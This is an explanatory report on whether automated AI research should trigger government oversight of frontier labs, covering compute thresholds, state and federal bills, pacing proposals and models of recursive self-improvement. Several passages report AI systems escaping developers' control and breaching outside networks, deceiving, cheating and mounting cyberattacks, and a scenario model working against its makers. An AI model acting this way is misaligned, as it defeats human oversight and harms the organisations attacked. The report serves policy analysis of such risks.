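# Should automated AI research trigger government oversight of frontier labs?

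## Automated AI research and the triggers that laws use now

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, including writing code, running experiments and choosing which experiments to run. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already give a growing share of this work to their own models. Some legislators, researchers and lab leaders want governments to treat that change as a trigger, a measurable condition that activates a legal duty or a government power. The laws now in force mostly use a different trigger, the amount of computation used to build a model.

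AI research can be partly or fully automated. In partial automation, a researcher sets the question, an AI system writes and runs the code, and the researcher reads the results and decides what to try next. When research is fully automated, AI systems do all of this without people, including deciding what to try next. The labs are somewhere between the two. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, collected the labs' own figures in its September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days.

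The worry is that automated AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this compresses years of progress into months or less, it is usually called an intelligence explosion. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but GovAI estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a lab can copy a model and run the copies in parallel. GovAI calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary.

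A lab can use a model in its own research for months before any customer sees it, and may never release it. This use of a model for the lab's own work is called internal deployment. Inspectors have no released product to test, there are no customers to complain, and the code, experiments and chip budgets are trade secrets. Yet harm can begin before release. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its testing of models that summer. Bonta alleges that experimental versions escaped the company's control and breached the systems of several organizations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents involving loss of control or access to outside networks.

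### What an oversight rule consists of

A threshold rule specifies what is measured, the level that triggers the rule, and the duty that follows. For example, American banks must file a report on any cash transaction above $10,000. A transaction that large is not in itself a crime, but the amount is easy to count and helps investigators decide where to look.

Keeping the parts separate helps because people who disagree about AI thresholds often disagree about only one of them. The same measure can trigger a light duty (tell the government) or a heavy one (stop), and a crude measure that is good enough for the light duty may be unfit for the heavy one.

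### The compute trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Four measures in Europe and the United States have based a trigger on it.

| Measure | Level | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | In force; enforceable against model providers since August 2026 |
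| US executive order (2023) | Over 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security and safety-test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, means of full shutdown, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |

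A developer can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct the model. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2×10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is a fifth above the American threshold and twelve times the European one.

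The same calculation lets us estimate the run's cost. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 managed in practice, the run takes 3×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost about $170 million, and 50,000 such chips would need about ten weeks to finish it. No other trigger in use offers as much for as little effort. A company cannot cross the threshold by accident, and it knows the run's size in advance because it has to book the chips. An auditor can check that size against invoices and hardware records without opening the model. The threshold also exempts university groups and small firms that could never afford such a run.

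A compute threshold written into a statute can come to miss capable models and catch ordinary ones. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. If they halve the requirement every year, the model in the example would need only 1.5×10^25 FLOP after three years, far below the American threshold, with no loss of capability. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware pushes ordinary models over any fixed threshold.

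The EU Act and SB 53 both count fine-tuning and similar work on a model after its initial training, but not the operations that the finished model performs in use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the computation that trained the example model would also be enough to generate some 6×10^13 tokens of output. A lab could use that much computation, or ten times as much, to let copies of the model think longer about research problems, and the legal figure would stay at 1.2×10^26. This is the most serious gap for automated AI research, because that research is done by running finished models. A compute count also doesn't show what people do with a model, so one that drafts emails and one that designs its own successor can have the same count.

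Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because a first filter only needs to identify the models that deserve a closer look, as the $10,000 rule does for cash. Regulators can also change the threshold as methods improve. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, recommend definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Such updates can account for efficiency gains but don't fix the other two weaknesses, because training compute doesn't measure what happens after training, wherever the threshold is set.

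### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results and number of users, and can adjust the threshold itself.

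The EU's rules changed in 2026, though less for frontier models than for other systems. In June the European Parliament adopted an amending package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The duties on general-purpose models became enforceable earlier, on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission has since been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15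 million.

It is less clear how far these powers reach into a lab. The duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it is debatable what they require for a model that the lab keeps for its own research. The legal threshold is still an amount of compute, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission's AI Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of technical developments that covered the automation of AI research.

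### California and New York

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, paired its compute test with the $100 million cost test so that it would not cover small developers as hardware got cheaper. It placed heavy duties on developers, who could not release a covered model or use it for most other purposes if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

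Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and criticised its trigger in his veto message. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The first objection is a reason to cover more small models, while the second is a reason to exempt many large ones.

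A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener and with the same 10^26 threshold. It imposes different duties and does not forbid any release. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish, and follow, a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The veto's criticism of compute as a measure applies equally to SB 53, but it matters less because a misplaced threshold would create extra paperwork for a developer rather than block a product.

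Although its duties are light, SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use of its models. The developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk. Reportable incidents include a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a later federal draft left out this kind of incident. A lab that hands its research to its models must therefore tell California about the risks, but it does not have to report how much of the research it has handed over.

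New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

California may soon go beyond this. On 7 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that, according to Focal News, would cap the share of computing power that leading labs may devote to recursive self-improvement. The bill is part of a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

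### The federal government

The federal government adopted a compute trigger before California did, then dropped it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a rare attempt to fit a compute threshold to a particular danger. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The AI Action Plan, released that July, made 103 recommendations but set no compute threshold for reporting. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the plan's description of AI as a race for global dominance.

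Trump brought back federal review in a voluntary form in June 2026. Under his order, the government can spend up to a month vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks before their public release, if the developer agrees, Newsday reported. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and according to PPC Land the White House cut the period after industry objected. In September a coalition asked the president to release the review's confidential terms, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, does the testing. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year and considers its system of secret, voluntary tests too weak for the danger.

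Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies accepted deadlines: each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors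 have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord sets duties but has no measure or level to trigger them. It binds six companies because they signed it, regardless of what their models can do.

### The capability trigger

A capability trigger is based on what a model can do. Testers might check whether it can break into a well-defended network unaided or help a novice make a biological weapon, and a result above a set level would require the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. This is much closer to what people fear than a count of operations, and it catches capable models regardless of their size. But nobody can run the full tests until the model exists. The tests also require expertise and close access, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the ability.

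Two pending bills in Congress build on such tests, and as of early December 2026 neither is law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would set up a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it, with independent organisations doing the verification. Because approval comes at release, a lab could presumably put a model to work on its own research well before it had to ask. (The SAFE AI Act, a third proposal, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well.)

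Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards, though Hashim and colleagues note that, like its rivals, it would let the government block dangerous models. The first version, H.R. 9925, went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July version used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covered, and risk to decide when the government could intervene. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its deployment or even its development, a provision that the think tank FAI calls unique. That power would extend to a model still inside the lab, but only if someone had told the Secretary about it.

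## The case for making automated AI research the trigger

No law now in force is triggered by the automation of AI research. The argument for such a law starts from gaps in the existing ones. A trigger based on training compute misses the work that finished models do inside a lab, and testers can measure a dangerous capability only once a model has it. Automated research would be an earlier trigger, because it is the process that might produce those capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

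The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described two routes to harm in a 2026 report. Automation could bring dangers sooner, leaving less time to build defences against threats such as an engineered virus. It could also reduce human oversight, which would matter most if a model with harmful tendencies took charge of building its successor. IFP adds that a lab whose internal models pull far ahead of the public ones could gain a great deal of economic power, or a large advantage in areas such as cyber operations and persuasion. IFP considers these risks plausible but hard to evaluate on present evidence. People who share this view propose different government responses, from outside checks on the labs' promises to an outright ban.

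### Checking the labs' claims

Dean Ball, the primary staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan according to the *Biography* on his website, wants the lightest response. He opposed SB 1047 and backed SB 53, and his position on automated research is consistent with both positions. He explained it in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

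Ball starts with a range of forecasts. In the most cautious, automation speeds up progress about as much as reasoning models did (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). By his count, labs released new models every six to nine months before reasoning models and every three to four months afterward. Another such speedup would bring noticeably better models every month or two. The most extreme forecast is an intelligence explosion, in which superintelligence arrives between a few months and two years after automated research begins in earnest. Ball expects something in between but considers both extremes possible. He writes that "the most salient fact" for policymakers is "the uncertainty itself".

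Ball concludes from that uncertainty that governments can't ignore automated AI research, because even its mildest version would be a sudden acceleration of a field that already affects national security. But he also concludes that governments don't know enough to write good safety standards for it, and that advanced AI will itself change which standards are possible and desirable. He therefore opposes prescriptive standards for now, and thinks trying to write them would probably make safety practices worse.

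Ball wants verification instead. SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require large developers to have safety plans, but nobody routinely checks that they follow them. Ball compares this to a world where Walmart must publish its accounts and no auditors exist. He cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that it said had helped to build itself. Within 24 hours, an advocacy group called The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53. OpenAI's safety policy was ambiguous in places, and no trusted body could settle the matter, so people argued about it online.

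Ball proposes that private organisations with expert staff, overseen by federal agencies, check labs' claims and report on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security. A statute could create these organisations, or an insurer could make passing an inspection a condition of covering a lab. He warns that high fees could keep new companies out, the industry could capture its inspectors, or inspections could become a formality.

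Strictly speaking, Ball's plan has no threshold. He considers the automation already under way reason enough to start building the inspectorate, so he doesn't need to measure it. The plan's weakness is that inspectors can only hold a lab to what it has promised. A company whose safety plan puts no limit on automated research could hand all of that research to its models and still pass every inspection. The external auditors that six companies agreed in December to hire may have the same problem.

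### Setting the threshold in advance

In July 2026, employees of the frontier labs made a more ambitious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. It warns that automated research could push AI capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. Competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask it to use them yet. One signatory added that the plan works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

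IFP examined three claims behind the letter: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace is a good response. It found empirical support for the first claim but could not be certain of it. The other two rest more on qualitative argument, and IFP could not rule them out. It also objected that "pacing" could mean almost any policy, and proposed an if-then rule as a narrower version.

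The "if" is a threshold that analysts would set in advance by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. The "then" would be an incentive for any lab that crossed the threshold to move computing power and staff out of those activities. Some would go to spreading the benefits of existing AI, by serving more users or building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The rest would go to research that makes further automation safer, or to society's defences against new capabilities. IFP thinks that under such a rule AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It worries about leaps like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which greatly raised what AI could do in cybersecurity, happening every week or every day.

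Deciding in advance is attractive because people with opposite forecasts can accept the same rule. Someone who expects automation to make little difference to the speed of progress should not mind a limit that applies only if it makes a large one. But this depends on what the threshold measures. If it counted the share of code that AI writes, for example, a lab could cross it without any acceleration, and the sceptic would have agreed to a real restriction. IFP wants thresholds based on careful analysis, and leaves open which activities they should cover and whether the government should influence where the freed resources go.

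Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if the danger never came. IFP would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times Kornbluh's estimate of its current budget, and have it lead a consortium with industry to develop ways of verifying what labs do. There is also a political reason to act soon. If a serious incident comes first, IFP expects the public to demand action and politicians to adopt crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would also block AI's use in solving other problems.

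### A speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the time to slow down had come for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet.

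Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive, cheat and mount cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment (making models reliably pursue what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

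The second essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
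- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes this as a set of capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

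The fourth principle bears most directly on automated research. Amodei points out that self-improvement is a spectrum. Labs have used AI for years to filter data and speed up the mathematics on their chips, and at the far end a model would build its successor with nobody involved or able to follow the work. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

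Because a new model starts the clock whether AI does a tenth of the lab's research or nearly all of it, officials would not have to measure how automated the lab is. They would still need to define "significantly greater capabilities", and a lab that improved its models in small steps might argue that none of them qualified. They would also have to detect forbidden use of a model inside the company, which is harder than recording the date training ended.

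Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

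#### How much time a wait would buy

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control, and nothing advances during each wait, the total gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait for everyone but won't adopt it alone. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

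By the same arithmetic, a 60-day wait would gain 360 days, roughly the extra year that Amodei hopes for. Forecasters who have modelled the wait expect it to gain much less time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

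| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delay can exceed the wait itself because each new generation has to wait again. It is still much shorter than Häggström calculated because research continues in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would have even less effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, since Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. That may be a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland's estimate for the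 longer wait generously assumes that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, the estimated delay from Amodei's proposal is much shorter than the year or two that he says would make a difference.

Lifland supports a longer wait, but would prefer that labs pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed, the labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing that lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing down at home might also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal.

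#### Regulatory capture and the other labs

Opponents of Amodei's plan say it would regulate too much. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company would shape the rules to suit itself. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

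The point about custom models does not apply if the rules cover only companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh says they would. The point about fixed costs is stronger, because a company trying to catch up would have to pay for evaluators and risk assessments before it earned what the leaders earn. Anthropic's own record also gives reason for suspicion. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation. Weak rules that keep out strict ones are also a form of capture, though not the burden on small firms that Sacks describes. Amodei's November essay goes further than the draft bill. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,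 2026), he says that states should be free to exceed federal rules in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits.

OpenAI's leaders have moved in the same direction but would use another trigger. Sam Altman backed Amodei's September call within hours. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. This trigger would depend on an AI's capability, regardless of whether the lab reached it through human or automated research. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also supported the direction of the September plan, and has since endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on human control of AI. Hassabis spoke of getting the "balance right" with governments and has not committed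 to a particular waiting period. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days before Amodei's first essay.

### Limits and bans

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it is the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs companies use to develop frontier models, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

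A limit on inputs is easier to plan for and audit than a limit on capability growth. A lab decides beforehand how many chips to give to research, but it learns how much a model has improved only after building and testing it, and the answer depends on the tests. Lifland prefers caps on research computing to Amodei's capability thresholds. However, a lab can get more out of a fixed number of chips, and automated research may be good at finding ways to do so. The oversight power would partly address this problem by requiring people to stay involved, although an employee who approves hundreds of machine-written experiments a day may provide little oversight.

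The draft contains the powers and leaves CAISI to decide how strictly to use them. Most would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. By IFP's reading, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have put full automation of AI research at 2028. The Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but in the meantime the government would be reacting to dangers one at a time.

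The bill has one Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That aim is narrower than controlling research inside a lab, and other Republicans may find it easier to support.

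Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, plans a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties, citing CNBC's account of a summary. The ban's scope depends on what "recursively improve" means. If it means improvement with no people involved, the ban would forbid something that labs can't yet do, but if it includes any model that helps to build the next one, the ban would forbid a large part of what they do every day.

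### Government as a participant

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could be trusted to manage superintelligence. He expected the US government to launch and lead a superintelligence project by about 2027 or 2028. The leading researchers would work in a secure facility, and the government would be in control as AI automated AI research.

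In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, the government intervenes late. A fictional company automates its research while officials depend on it for information, and they take a share of control only after a whistleblower reveals that the latest model may be working against its makers. A joint committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to keep racing or slow down, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice. Aschenbrenner's government acts because it understands the stakes in time, not because of a leak, but neither scenario has a legal threshold that would have brought the government in sooner.

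### International red lines

Scientists proposed an international limit on self-improvement before most of these American plans existed. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese and Western researchers agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. But a lab could automate nearly all of its research and still comply, as long as staff signed off on each new model.

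The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. It gave unauthorised self-improvement as one possible example and left the final list to governments.

Britain's plan extends beyond that deadline. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Burnham intends to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Its central principle is that humans must always control AI. Governments still have to negotiate how much of its own research a lab could automate under the compact.

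## Whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to matter

A trigger based on automated research is worth having only if automation speeds up AI progress and the extra speed can do harm outside the lab. The best-known sceptics mostly dispute the second condition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from adopting those products, which is slow. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers.

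### Slow adoption

The adoption of reasoning models in 2025 fits this pattern. According to figures from Sam Altman quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement, if it comes, to be "an exception to these patterns". A lab might build a far better model in a month, but hospitals, banks and armies would still need years to work out how to use it.

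They conclude that law should govern how people use AI, respond to the harm it does and make society more resilient. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so a spam filter can stop the fraud better than the model can. Regulators who already oversee medicine or lending could set rules for AI in those fields, and courts could make companies pay for damage. None of these measures requires officials to know how a lab does its research.

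Adoption may be getting faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, now makes up more of the total.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a lab can put its own new model to work on research without persuading customers or satisfying a regulator. OpenAI's experimental agents allegedly broke into Hugging Face without having been released as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better-defended networks would have stopped the agents, and that California's lawsuit is an example of the law responding to harm. That answer is good for harms that a company can pay for afterwards, but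 much weaker for the loss of control that worries Amodei.

### Experiments, chips and ordinary work

Other sceptics think AI could transform the economy quickly but doubt that the change will start in AI labs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Soon afterwards, they and Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs.

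Some argue that research contributes only a modest part of economic growth, and that most of AI's value will come from doing the work most people do. Research also takes a wide range of skills, so an AI system able to do all of it could do many other jobs too. If so, people would see automation across the economy before any lab could do without its researchers, and an oversight trigger based on automation inside labs would measure the wrong thing.

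Even if this is right about value, automated AI research could still be dangerous. The few thousand people who do frontier AI research are a negligible part of the workforce, so automating their jobs would barely affect national statistics even if it doubled the speed at which models improved.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that the supply of chips limits the speed of AI research, because researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a lab gained a million automated researchers but no extra chips, most of them would be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

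### Forethought's model

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has modelled what happens if chips stay the same and only software improves, an approach Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out in 2025. The result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Dividing the extra effort by the doubled workforce gives the change in time:

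length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates until the software nears some physical or mathematical limit. If r is below 1, progress slows even though no human is delaying it. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
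|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 11 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 16 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 124 months |

Nobody has a good estimate of r for frontier models. Epoch's researchers estimated about 1.4 for computer vision, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, and about 0.8 for a leading chess program, which is below it. In later work for Forethought, Davidson used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The median implies a mild acceleration, with a 32-fold gain taking 16 months instead of the 20 it would take without acceleration. The range includes both an explosion and a rapid stall.

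A shortage of chips makes an explosion less likely. In a common economic model (Cobb-Douglas), research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so doubling labour alone multiplies effort by √2, or about 1.4. The exponent in the formula becomes 1/r − 1/2, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. An r of 1.2 or 1.4 would then be too low, unless those estimates already included the bottleneck.

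Labour and chips could be even worse substitutes than that. If effort is their harmonic mean, for example, unlimited labour with a fixed stock of chips can at most double the pace. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well one replaces the other, using data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. Labour easily replaces chips in one version of their model, but hardly does in the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Forethought's reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that a lab with abundant labour would design smaller and more informative experiments. The models can't settle this, so evidence from inside the labs matters a great deal.

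### The work that AI already does

Anthropic published some of its own figures in *When AI builds itself*. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its software, and that its success rate on the hardest, vaguest coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A recurring test measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

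Anthropic found that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines of code without regard to quality.

Even if the code were just as good, research would speed up less than eightfold. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes that half eight times faster, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the time it did before, which is a speedup of about 1.8 times. If coding takes a quarter of the day, the speedup is less than 1.3 times. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, used standard economic models to argue that the eightfold figure implies coding agents alone more than double the speed of research, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

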